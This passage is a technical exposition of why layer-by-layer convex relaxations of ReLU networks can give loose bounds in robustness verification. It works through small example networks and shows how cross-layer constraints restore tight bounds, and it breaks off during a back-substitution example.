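# Why constraints between non-adjacent layers matter for tight bounds in neural network verification

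## How linear constraints are used to certify a network

Neural network verification means proving that a statement about a trained network holds for every input in some region, whereas testing can only check a sample of those inputs. Researchers most often try to prove robustness. An image classifier may label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy whose pixels differ imperceptibly, and a proof of robustness shows that no change up to a stated size causes such an error. Many verifiers construct their proofs by replacing the network with a set of linear inequalities. How much they can prove depends on which inequalities they use, and in particular on whether each one describes a single layer or relates values several layers apart.

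The networks here alternate two operations. An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) step then replaces every negative entry with zero, so ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). Each entry that goes through a ReLU step is a neuron. Many papers count an affine map and the ReLU step after it as one layer. The rest of this report counts them as two, as *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) does, because this makes it easier to describe how far apart two layers are.

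### What a verifier has to prove

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) states the general problem as a claim that a network f maps every input x in a set X to an output f(x) in a set Y. For robustness around an image x₀, X is usually a box containing every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x₀ by at most some ε. Y contains the outputs that give the correct class a higher score than every other class.

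The margin is the correct class's score minus a rival class's score. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) defines a network as robust if the smallest margin, over all inputs in the box and all rivals, is positive. Subtraction is affine, so a verifier can fold it into the last layer. The task is then to prove a lower bound on the output of a single-output network over the box. A ten-class classifier needs nine such bounds, one per rival. If the verifier proves a bound of 0.3, no input in the box can flip the label to that rival. A bound of −0.2 is inconclusive, because the true minimum could be −0.2 or well above zero.

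The annual competition for these tools poses problems in the same form. Each instance consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A tool earns 10 points for proving the property or finding a valid counterexample. It earns nothing if it times out or answers "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

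That scoring mirrors a distinction between soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if the property really holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. Liu and colleagues call a verifier complete if it never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. Every method in their survey is sound, and many are not complete. Mao and colleagues put completeness in terms of bounds, which suits the margin problem better: a complete method returns the exact bounds for every network and every input set. (All of this assumes exact arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues point out that networks actually run in floating point, so the verdict on a counterexample very close to the boundary can change with the details of execution.)

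### Why exact answers are expensive

The ReLUs, not the affine layers, make the problem difficult. Each ReLU has two regimes: it passes a positive input through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If the regime of every neuron were known, the whole network would reduce to one affine map and the minimum would be easy to compute. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of regimes to check. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked on networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Their solver splits on far fewer neurons than that figure suggests. Even so, Salman and colleagues reported that finding the smallest harmful perturbation of a single example on a network of that size could take several hours.

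Better engineering helps a great deal on particular networks, but it probably cannot remove the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. The complementary problem, deciding whether no such input exists, is in coNP, the class of problems where a "no" answer has short evidence that can be checked quickly (here, a counterexample). *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) lists several versions of the robustness question for ReLU networks as coNP-complete. Such problems have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

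Exact verification is hard even for shallow networks. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that it is coNP-hard for networks with one ReLU layer and one output. The proof encodes a graph in the network. Each edge between vertices i and j has an integer weight w, positive or negative, and the network adds up the terms w·|xᵢ − xⱼ|, computing each absolute value with two ReLUs. The output can exceed zero exactly when the vertices can be split into two groups so that the weights of the edges between the groups sum to more than zero. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete, so a fast, exact verifier for these networks would also solve that problem quickly.

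### Trading exactness for a linear program

A linear program minimizes a linear function subject to linear inequalities, and solvers can do this in polynomial time. Convex relaxation turns the verification problem into a linear program. The verifier keeps each affine layer as an exact equation and replaces each equation y = ReLU(x) with linear inequalities that the true pair (x, y) always satisfies. The variables are all the values in the network, from the input through every hidden layer to the output, and the solver finds the assignment with the smallest output.

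The solver's minimum is a safe lower bound because every real run of the network satisfies all the inequalities. The solver may also minimise over unreachable points, which are combinations of internal values that the inequalities allow but no input produces. Including these points can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the method is sound whichever valid inequalities the verifier picks. They are also why the method is generally not complete. If the smallest output occurs only at unreachable points, the bound is loose.

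The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it, and it consists of all weighted averages of the set's points. A linear inequality that holds at every point in the set also holds at these averages, so no system of linear inequalities can fit the set more tightly than its convex hull. The projection of a set of pairs (x, y) onto x contains every x that appears in at least one pair, whatever the value of y. The range of outputs that a relaxation allows is the projection of its whole feasible set onto the output variable.

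Take a single ReLU whose input x ranges over [−1, 1]. Its graph consists of two segments, a flat one from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and a rising one from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The convex hull is the triangle with those three corners, and three inequalities describe it:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ (x + 1)/2.

The first two constraints hold for a ReLU on any input. The third is the chord across the top of the graph, and it is valid only while x stays in [−1, 1]. Projecting the triangle onto y gives [0, 1], which is exactly the ReLU's range on this interval, so the relaxation gives exact output bounds for this neuron alone. But it does not preserve the exact relation between x and y. At x = 0 the real output is 0, while the triangle allows anything from 0 to 0.5.

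For an input range [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the chord is y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), and the slack at x = 0 is −lu/(u − l). Shrinking the range from [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5] cuts that slack from 0.5 to 0.25. Because the chord depends on l and u, a verifier needs bounds on a neuron's input before it can construct the triangle. It can get them by solving the same kind of program on the earlier part of the network, so loose bounds in early layers produce larger triangles in later ones.

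Some neurons are stable and need no triangle. If l ≥ 0, the neuron computes y = x over the whole region, and if u ≤ 0, it computes y = 0. The verifier can write either case as a linear equation. An unstable neuron is active for some allowed inputs and inactive for others, and all of the looseness in a triangle relaxation comes from unstable neurons.

Many tools use a relaxation coarser than the triangle because it is faster. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compares the common choices. Interval bound propagation keeps only the range of each value, here 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, and drops the dependence on x. DeepPoly keeps the chord and a single lower line, typically y ≥ 0 or y ≥ x. Tools that aim for exact answers also use linear relaxation. For example, α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound,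 which splits a problem into cases and bounds each case.

### One neuron at a time, or several together

The triangle is the convex hull of one ReLU's graph, so no relaxation that looks only at a neuron's own input and output can beat it. Relaxations of this type are called single-neuron relaxations. Mao and colleagues illustrate their weakness with a network that does nothing at all:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x in [−1, 1].

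The output is 0 for every input. As a network, it copies x into two values a and b, computes c = ReLU(a) and d = ReLU(b), and returns c − d. Now give each of the two neurons its own triangle. For a given x, the value c can be as high as (x + 1)/2, while d can be as low as 0 or x, whichever is larger. The largest difference the inequalities allow is therefore

(x + 1)/2 − max(0, x) = (1 − |x|)/2,

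which peaks at 0.5 when x = 0. By symmetry the smallest difference is −0.5. The relaxation returns the range [−0.5, 0.5] for a function that is identically zero. (Intervals give [−1, 1], and so does DeepPoly with either of its two usual lower lines.) The point responsible for the upper bound has x = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 0. Each neuron's triangle allows its own half of that assignment, and neither triangle contains any trace of the fact that the two neurons received the same input.

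A multi-neuron relaxation uses inequalities that each involve several neurons of a layer. As x runs from −1 to 1, the vector (a, b, c, d) moves in a straight line from (−1, −1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 0), then in another straight line to (1, 1, 1, 1). Every point on this path satisfies c = d. Because this equation is linear, it also holds for all weighted averages of those points, which make up the path's convex hull. The bound on c − d is therefore exactly 0.

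The hull in this example still contains unreachable points, such as (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), which would need a ReLU to turn 0 into 0.5. This point does not loosen the bounds because the output there is still 0. A loose relaxation can therefore give exact output bounds, provided that none of its unreachable points produces an output below the true minimum or above the true maximum.

The joint treatment also depends on which constraints on a and b the verifier has kept when it reaches the ReLU step. Here it has kept a = b. If it had kept only the two ranges, with a and b each free in [−1, 1], the joint hull over that square would be the product of the two triangles. No inequality would link c to d, and the bound would go back to ±0.5.

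Including stable neurons in constraints can also tighten bounds. For inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, the larger input equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the only unstable neuron is the one that receives x₁ − x₂. The triangle allows this neuron an output of up to (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Adding x₂ gives an upper bound of (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, although the true maximum is 1. Grouping unstable neurons does not help because there is only one. Mao and colleagues get the exact answer by including x₂, which a stable neuron carries through the same layer, in the inequality for the unstable neuron. ReLU(x₁ − x₂) never exceeds 1 − x₂, and adding x₂ to both sides gives an upper bound of 1. Changing the network would not help, because Baader and colleagues proved that the triangle cannot give exact bounds for any finite ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers.

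Tjandraatmadja and Anderson (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, derive the tightest relaxation of one ReLU together with all the inputs of the affine map that feeds it, when those inputs range over a box. They call it a single-neuron relaxation because it handles one ReLU at a time, but Baader and colleagues group it with multi-neuron relaxations. The relaxation can require exponentially many inequalities, but an algorithm can find a violated one in linear time and add inequalities only as needed.

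Joint treatment becomes computationally demanding as the groups grow, so practical methods limit their size. Ignoring the computation required is useful for the theory. Mao and colleagues write P₁ for the relaxation that takes the convex hull of each layer's complete input-output graph, over the convex set of values that the previous layers' constraints allow. By definition, no relaxation that works one layer at a time is tighter.

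For a network with a single ReLU step, P₁ is exact. The affine map before the step sends the input box exactly onto a convex set, and P₁ takes the convex hull of the ReLU step's graph over that set. Only an affine output remains, and an affine function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull. This argument fails if another ReLU step follows, because the rest of the network is then no longer affine. A verifier that treats every layer as well as possible, but one at a time, can therefore still lose precision.

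## Why layer-by-layer constraints allow points that no input produces

Two ReLU steps are enough to make P₁ lose precision. Mao and colleagues prove this with a very small network, whose output carries a free scaling constant. With that constant set to 1, the network takes an input x in [−1, 1] and computes

u₁ = ReLU(x + 1),  u₂ = ReLU(x),

y = 2|u₁ − 1| + 2|u₂ − 0.5|.

A ReLU network has no absolute-value operation, but |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), so four more neurons do the job:

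p₁ = ReLU(u₁ − 1),  p₂ = ReLU(1 − u₁),  p₃ = ReLU(u₂ − 0.5),  p₄ = ReLU(0.5 − u₂),

y = 2(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄).

This network, the running example, has five layers: an affine map that computes x + 1 and x, a ReLU that outputs u₁ and u₂, an affine map that computes the inputs to the four p neurons, a second ReLU, and a weighted sum.

### The true range and the range P₁ returns

On [−1, 1] the value x + 1 is never negative, so u₁ = x + 1. The neuron u₂ is unstable. As x rises from −1 to 0, the pair (u₁, u₂) moves along a line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and as x rises from 0 to 1, it moves along a second segment from (1, 0) to (2, 1). These two segments are the reachable set of the first ReLU step, meaning all the values the pair takes for x in the interval.

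The output y is twice the distance from (u₁, u₂) to the point (1, 0.5), measured along the axes as |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 0.5|. The bent path never comes closer to (1, 0.5) than 0.5, so y never falls below 1. It falls from 3 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0, stays at 1 until x = 0.5, and then climbs back to 3 at x = 1, so its true range is [1, 3].

P₁ treats the first affine map exactly. For the first ReLU step it takes the convex hull of the step's graph, which gives

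u₁ = x + 1,  u₂ ≥ 0,  u₂ ≥ x,  u₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2.

Projected onto (u₁, u₂), this is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). Two of its sides form the reachable path. No input produces the points inside the triangle or those between the endpoints of the third side, including its midpoint (1, 0.5).

If the remaining layers are run exactly from (1, 0.5), all four p neurons receive 0 and output 0, so y = 0. The constraints for the later layers hold for exact runs from every point in the triangle, so they allow this run, and P₁'s lower bound is at most 0. P₁'s constraints also require ReLU outputs to be nonnegative, so the bound is exactly 0, while the true minimum is 1.

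P₁ returns [0, 3], and the upper bound is correct. The final layer is linear, so the largest y that P₁ allows is the largest y among exact runs that start in the triangle. Since y is a convex function of (u₁, u₂), it is largest at a corner, and the three corners give 3, 1 and 3.

Suppose the verifier has to prove that y is always greater than 0.5. This is true by a wide margin, but a lower bound of 0 is too low to prove it. The verifier can run the real network on the x where the linear program reached its minimum, here x = 0. This gives y = 1, so the true minimum is between 0 and 1, but the relaxation can't narrow that range further.

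In the running example, the best possible joint treatment of every layer gives the same interval as the version of the triangle relaxation that needs the least computation, which treats one neuron at a time. With a separate triangle for each ReLU, the constraints on u₁ and u₂ are the same as before. The inputs of p₁ and p₂ range over [−1, 1], and their chords give p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1. The inputs of p₃ and p₄ range over [−0.5, 0.5], and their chords give p₃ + p₄ ≤ 0.5. So the upper bound on y is 3, and the lower bound is again 0. Joint treatment did help in the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), where a constraint on two neurons removed the whole error.

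The following values show where the bad assignment comes from.

| Assignment | x | u₁ | u₂ | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real run from x = −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Real run from x = 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Average of those two runs | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Real run from x = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
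| Where P₁ reaches its minimum | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any system of linear constraints that allows two runs must also allow their average. That alone does no damage in this example, because the average of the runs from −1 and 1 has y = 3. In fact every complete run satisfies y ≥ 1, so every average of complete runs does too. The assignment in the last row is a splice. Up to u₁ and u₂ it matches the average of two runs, and from there on it is a fresh, exact run that starts from the averaged values. Convexity does not force a relaxation to allow this splice. P₁ allows it because it derives its constraints one layer at a time. (The single inequality y ≥ 1 would remove it, but deriving that inequality means looking at both ReLU steps together.)

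### Why constraints on later layers cannot remove the point

Nothing in the second half of the program rules out (1, 0.5), even though the solver handles all the constraints at once.

In the running example, the constraints for the first two layers involve x, u₁, u₂ and the two ReLU inputs. The constraints for the last three layers involve u₁, u₂, the inputs and outputs of the p neurons, and y. The two groups share only u₁ and u₂, and no constraint connects the remaining variables of one group to those of the other. If an assignment that satisfies the earlier group and an assignment that satisfies the later group agree on u₁ and u₂, they can therefore be combined into one that satisfies the whole program.

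So a pair (u₁, u₂) is excluded only if it violates the earlier constraints or if no values in the later layers satisfy the later constraints with it. The second never happens to a pair that the earlier constraints allow. P₁ derives the later constraints for the entire triangle, because the earlier constraints only restrict (u₁, u₂) to that triangle. Running the later layers exactly from any point in the triangle, including points that no input produces, must therefore give values that satisfy the later constraints.

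Mao and colleagues prove this for a network of any depth. Pick a layer i. Let A be the constraints that P₁ derives for the layers up to i, and let B be the constraints that it derives for the layers after i. Write π for the projection onto the values of layer i. Their lemma says that

π(A and B together) = π(A).

Their proof has two steps. The first is that

π(A and B together) = π(A) ∩ π(B),

which is the joining argument above. (They get it from Fourier–Motzkin elimination, a procedure that removes variables from a system of linear inequalities one at a time. Removing the variables before layer i leaves B unchanged, because B does not contain them.) The other step is that π(B) contains π(A), because the verifier derived B to be valid for every value in π(A). The intersection is therefore just π(A). However many layers follow, and however carefully the verifier treats each of them, they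 do not shrink the set of values allowed at layer i.

One might suspect that the trouble is lost information about the input, and that it would go away if each layer also carried a copy of x. The running example already does this, since u₁ − 1 equals x. The true relation between the two hidden values is u₂ = ReLU(u₁ − 1), which forces u₂ to be 0 when u₁ is 1. But this relation is bent, and linear constraints can retain only its hull:

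max(0, u₁ − 1) ≤ u₂ ≤ u₁/2.

Adding another copy of x to the hidden layer does not fix the problem. The triple (x, u₁, u₂) = (0, 1, 0.5) is the average of the reachable triples (−1, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 1), so P₁ must still contain it.

A limit on P₁'s bounds follows almost at once. Cut a network f into a first part f₁ and a second part f₂, so that f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)), and let X be the input region. The set of values that P₁ allows at the cut is convex and contains everything in f₁(X), so it contains the convex hull of f₁(X). By the lemma, the constraints on f₂ remove none of these values. And an exact run of f₂ from any of them satisfies every later constraint. Hence

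P₁'s lower bound ≤ the minimum of f₂ over the convex hull of f₁(X),

and likewise P₁'s upper bound is at least the maximum of f₂ over that hull. Mao and colleagues state this as a second lemma. It holds for every layer-local relaxation, since none is tighter than P₁.

The lemma applies at any cut, and some cuts reveal more than others. In the running example:

- A cut before the first ReLU step reveals nothing. The pair (x + 1, x) traces a straight segment, which is its own convex hull, so the lemma only says that the bound is at most 1.
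- A cut just after the first ReLU step gives 0, since the hull contains (1, 0.5). A cut one layer later, after the second affine map, gives the same value.
- A cut after the second ReLU step gives 1 again. The reachable values of (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄) do not form a convex set, but only a linear sum remains, so taking their hull does not change the minimum.

For networks with two ReLU steps, P₁ achieves the limit at the middle cut. The part before the cut has one ReLU step, so P₁ allows exactly the hull of its outputs. The part after the cut also has one ReLU step, and P₁ bounds such a network exactly over any convex set. In deeper networks, P₁'s bounds can be looser than the limit at every individual cut. P₁ applies the next ReLU step to the unreachable points it allowed at one layer and includes the results in the averages it takes there, so the set it allows can be larger than the hull of the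 values that next layer actually takes.

### When a loss occurs and when it does not

Mao and colleagues identify two conditions that together guarantee a loss. Some layer's reachable set must not be convex, so its convex hull contains unreachable points, and the rest of the network must take its extreme value over that hull at one of those points. Strictly, it must take that value only at unreachable points. If it also takes the value at a reachable point, as it does when the output is constant, the cut shows no loss.

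Changing one sign in the running example separates the two conditions. Replacing |u₂ − 0.5| with |u₂ + 0.5| makes y twice the distance to (1, −0.5). The first half of the network doesn't change, so the bent path and the triangle around it stay the same. The triangle's closest point to (1, −0.5) is its corner (1, 0), which the network reaches at x = 0, so the minimum of y is 1 over both the triangle and the path. The maximum over both is 5, at (2, 1). P₁ therefore returns the exact range [1, 5], although almost all of the triangle is still unreachable.

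Conversely, any layer whose reachable set is bounded, closed and not convex can be followed by layers that make the bound loose. These layers compute the distance to an unreachable point in the set's convex hull, using two ReLUs per coordinate. The distance is 0 at that point and positive at every reachable one. The running example does this with the point (1, 0.5).

A network with two inputs gives a second picture, in which the reachable set has some area. Mao and colleagues let x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1] and compute

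u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5),  u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

y = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|.

The affine map turns the input square into a tilted rectangle, and the ReLU step sets negative coordinates to zero, which moves those points onto the axes. The result is the solid triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments that extend along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The convex hull of this set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and no input reaches three quarters of its area. The point (1, 1) lies on the outer edge of the hull, halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), and gives y = 0, although the true minimum is 1. The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) produce those two endpoints, but their average, (−1, 0), produces (0.5, 0.5), where y = 1.

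Both ReLUs of the first step are unstable in this network, while only one is in the running example. One unstable ReLU bends the path enough for P₁ to lose precision, and the loss occurs in the same way in both cases.

P₁ allows only reachable values if every layer's reachable set is a convex polytope, meaning a bounded region described by finitely many linear inequalities. Mao and colleagues prove this layer by layer, starting from the input region, which is convex by assumption. Suppose the values P₁ allows before some layer are exactly the reachable ones. P₁ then takes the convex hull of that layer's graph, and projecting this hull onto the layer's outputs gives the convex hull of the reachable outputs. Because the reachable outputs already form a convex set, the hull adds no points, so the values P₁ allows after the layer are also exactly the reachable ones. This holds through the last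 layer, so both output bounds are exact.

Affine layers always meet this requirement, and so do ReLU steps whose neurons are all stable. A ReLU step with unstable neurons may also meet it. In the network for the maximum of two inputs in [0, 1], the reachable pairs (ReLU(x₁ − x₂), x₂) fill a solid triangle, so taking the convex hull adds no points. This is why a joint constraint on that layer could give the exact maximum. Mao and colleagues note that the same is true of a network that takes the maximum of any number of such inputs, two at a time.

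The number of unstable neurons is therefore a poor guide to whether P₁ is exact. The shape of the reachable set is a better guide, but it does not always settle the question for a particular network. If the set is convex at every layer, the bounds are exact. A non-convex set at some layer means only that some choice of later layers would lose precision, and the sign change above shows that the network's actual later layers may not lose any.

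### How large the error can be

The error in the running example is 1, and multiplying the output weights makes it as large as one likes. With 2T in place of 2,

y = 2T|u₁ − 1| + 2T|u₂ − 0.5|,

the true minimum is T, while P₁ still returns 0. Mao and colleagues give this rescaling as the last step of the proof sketch on their conference poster. Negating the final layer turns the example upside down and puts the same error in the upper bound.

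The full theorem covers every convex polytope of inputs that contains more than one point, not only the interval [−1, 1]. For each such polytope and every finite T > 0, there is a ReLU network whose true minimum exceeds P₁'s lower bound by at least T. There is also one whose true maximum falls short of P₁'s upper bound by at least T. Mao and colleagues prove this by applying an affine map that collapses the polytope to an interval [a, b], then rescaling that interval to [−1, 1] and feeding it to the running example. These affine maps merge with the network's first layer, so the network still has only two ReLU steps, the smallest number for which P₁ can fail.

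The theorem still holds for smaller input regions, but the network constructed in the proof changes. The stretch multiplies the input by 2/(b − a). If the region is a box in which every coordinate may change by up to 0.01, and the affine map picks out one coordinate, the factor is 100. The networks constructed for small perturbations therefore have steep first layers. The theorem guarantees that bad networks exist for every region, but it doesn't establish how often training produces one.

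Mao and colleagues published these results at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a peer-reviewed machine learning conference. They state that they have formalised all the paper's theoretical results and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. They used Paper Formalizer, a tool they developed with a fourth colleague and describe in a separate manuscript under review. A successful Lean check rules out gaps in the deductions, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statements match the ones in the paper. Readers need this check less for the results about P₁ than for most of the others, because the proofs about P₁ are short enough to follow by hand.

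Mao and colleagues also extend the layer-by-layer theorem to every continuous, non-polynomial activation function, including tanh and the logistic sigmoid, so the failure does not depend on the sharp corner of the ReLU. Networks with these activations can approximate the bent path arbitrarily closely. Let Δ be the greatest distance from a point in the path's hull to the path itself. If the approximation stays within Δ/4 of the path, its hull still contains a point at least Δ/2 away from the approximation, and no input produces that point. A second network then approximates a multiple of the distance to that point.

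Absolute error can be made arbitrarily large just by changing units. Multiplying y by T makes the true range [T, 3T], while P₁ returns [0, 3T], but the ratio of the two lengths is 1.5 whatever T is. Relative error, which Mao and colleagues define as the length of the interval that P₁ returns divided by the length of the true one, is a more informative measure. They prove that it can also be arbitrarily large.

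Their construction uses a different first half, v₁ = ReLU(x) and v₂ = ReLU(1 − x), again with x in [−1, 1]. The reachable path runs from (0, 2) down to (0, 1) and then diagonally to (1, 0). Its hull is the triangle with those three corners. The function

h = v₁(v₁ + v₂ − 1)

is 0 along the whole path, since one of its two factors is always 0 there, and positive inside the triangle. Its largest value is 1/4, at the unreachable point (0.5, 1). They multiply h by 8T, which raises that peak to 2T, and approximate the result to within 1/2 by a ReLU network on the triangle. The true outputs then span an interval of length at most 1, while P₁'s interval has length at least 2T − 1, which is greater than T for any T above 1.

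The approximation is there because h is quadratic and a ReLU network is piecewise linear. For this input interval, a piecewise linear function can do the same work directly:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)).

Both terms equal x when x is between 0 and 1, and both are 0 when x is negative, so the network outputs 0 for every input in [−1, 1]. But at (v₁, v₂) = (0.5, 1), the average of the points that inputs −1 and 1 produce, the remaining layers give 0.5 − ReLU(1 − 1) = 0.5. No point of the triangle gives more than 0.5 or less than 0, so P₁ returns [0, 0.5]. The true interval has length 0, so P₁'s interval is longer than any multiple of it.

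## What makes a constraint cross-layer

One extra inequality repairs the running example. On [−1, 1] the value u₁ − 1 equals x, so p₁ = ReLU(u₁ − 1) and u₂ = ReLU(x) are the same number on every real run. (They are also equal outside the interval, because both are 0 when x < −1.) The inequality p₁ ≥ u₂ is therefore valid, and a verifier can add it to P₁'s constraints and remain sound. P₁ already requires p₄ ≥ 0.5 − u₂ and keeps p₂ and p₃ nonnegative, so

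y = 2(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) ≥ 2(p₁ + p₄) ≥ 2(u₂ + 0.5 − u₂) = 1.

This lower bound of 1 is the true minimum, and P₁'s upper bound of 3 was already exact, so the linear program now returns the true range [1, 3]. If the output weights are 2T instead of 2, the same inequality raises the lower bound from 0 to T, again the true minimum, so a single inequality can remove an arbitrarily large error.

The new inequality rules out the combination of u₂ = 0.5 with p₁ = 0. It still allows the pair (u₁, u₂) = (1, 0.5), as every valid set of linear constraints must, because that pair is the average of two reachable pairs. However, any assignment containing the pair must now have p₁ ≥ 0.5. P₁ also contains the equation p₁ − p₂ = u₁ − 1, because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t for every t. At this pair, the equation forces p₂ to equal p₁, so y is at least 2.

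P₁ cannot contain p₁ ≥ u₂, because its constraints on the second ReLU step must hold for exact runs from every point in the triangle of allowed pairs. The exact run from (1, 0.5) violates this inequality, since it gives p₁ = 0 and u₂ = 0.5. P₁ does contain the reverse inequality, p₁ ≤ u₂. Every pair in the triangle satisfies u₂ ≥ 0 and u₂ ≥ u₁ − 1, so u₂ is at least ReLU(u₁ − 1), which is p₁. Real runs satisfy p₁ = u₂, but P₁ contains only p₁ ≤ u₂, which does not help with a lower bound on y.

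### The values a constraint names and the layers behind it

Both halves of that equation involve the same two values, but they differ in how much of the network a verifier must examine to prove them. This is why P₁ contains only one half.

A verifier derives constraints from a window of consecutive layers. It takes the set S of values that the earlier constraints allow at the start of the window. It then keeps linear inequalities that hold for every point in S together with the exact values that the window's layers compute from that point. Mao and colleagues write P_r for the relaxation that keeps every constraint provable from windows of r layers, so P₁ uses windows of one layer. Their notation for a constraint lists the values from the start of the window to its end but omits S, even though S determines which inequalities are valid.

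The window that starts at (u₁, u₂) and ends at the p neurons covers an affine map and a ReLU step, and its constraints can involve both u₂ and p₁. They still cannot imply p₁ ≥ u₂, because S is the whole triangle and includes (1, 0.5). Extending the window forward to the output does not make y ≥ 1 provable either, because the longer window still has to include the exact run from (1, 0.5), where y = 0.

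Starting the window one layer earlier is enough to prove the missing inequality. The window then covers the first ReLU step, the affine map and the second ReLU step. The two values that enter the first ReLU step, x + 1 and x, together trace a straight segment. This segment is already convex, so S contains only reachable values and every run in the window is one the network can produce. On all of these runs p₁ equals u₂, so the inequality holds.

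The verifier must also keep the constraint that the first of those two values exceeds the second by exactly 1. If it kept only their ranges, [0, 2] and [−1, 1], S would be a rectangle containing (1, 0.5). Both coordinates are nonnegative, so the first ReLU step would leave them unchanged, and p₁ ≥ u₂ would fail as before. Even with a window that starts early enough, the verifier can still prove too little if it has discarded the relations between the values that enter the window.

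A constraint can also depend on several layers while naming only one. The inequality

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ ≥ 0.5

names nothing but the outputs of the second ReLU step. It is valid, because real outputs satisfy y ≥ 1 and y is twice this sum. P₁ allows all four values to be 0, so the inequality does not follow from single layers. Proving it takes the same three-layer window as p₁ ≥ u₂. Even y ≥ 1, which names a single value, depends on both ReLU steps.

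The constraint p₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 is the opposite case. It relates the network's input to a value four layers later, but it can be proved one layer at a time. The chord of p₁ gives p₁ ≤ u₁/2, and the first two layers give u₁ = x + 1.

| Constraint | Where the named values are | What its proof examines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 | Input and second ReLU step | One layer at a time |
| p₁ ≤ u₂ | First and second ReLU steps | One layer at a time |
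| p₁ ≥ u₂ | First and second ReLU steps | First ReLU step to second, jointly |
| p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ ≥ 0.5 | Second ReLU step only | First ReLU step to second, jointly |

A constraint is cross-layer if its validity depends on how several consecutive layers act together. Only the last two rows of the table qualify. We can show that a valid constraint is cross-layer by finding an assignment that P₁ allows and the constraint forbids. P₁ contains every inequality that follows from a single layer, so no combination of those inequalities implies such a constraint. P₁ allows the assignment with x = 0, u₁ = 1, u₂ = 0.5 and all four p values equal to 0, but both cross-layer constraints in the table forbid it.

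Some networks need a constraint with several neurons from each ReLU step. In the earlier example with two inputs, the first step computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5),  u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

and the output is y = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. P₁ returns a lower bound of 0 there, although the true minimum is 1. For this network, let p₁ = ReLU(u₁ − 1), p₂ = ReLU(1 − u₁), p₃ = ReLU(u₂ − 1) and p₄ = ReLU(1 − u₂). The inequality that closes the gap is

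p₁ + p₃ ≥ u₁ + u₂ − 1.

The inequality is valid because it holds whichever of the first two ReLUs are active. Their inputs add up to −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1 because x₁ ≥ −1, so if both are active, u₁ + u₂ is at most 1 and the right-hand side is at most 0. If only u₁ is active, the right-hand side is u₁ − 1, and p₁ is at least that large. The same argument works if only u₂ is active. If neither is active, the right-hand side is −1.

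Adding p₂ ≥ 1 − u₁ and p₄ ≥ 1 − u₂ to the inequality gives y ≥ 1. An exact run from the unreachable pair (1, 1) has p₁ = p₃ = 0, but the inequality's right-hand side is 1, so P₁ cannot contain this constraint either. The proof needs both the bound on the sum of the two ReLU inputs and the fact that a ReLU sets negative inputs to zero. These facts can no longer be combined once P₁ has replaced the reachable pairs with their convex hull.

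### Combining constraints from different layers

Many verifiers produce inequalities that relate distant layers but are not cross-layer constraints. DeepPoly, for example, bounds a value by back-substitution. It writes the value as a linear expression in the previous layer's values, replaces each of those with a linear bound in terms of the layer before that, and continues until the expression contains only input values.

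In the running example, one such calculation is

y ≥ 2p₄ ≥ 1 − 2u₂ ≥ 1 − (x + 1) = −x.

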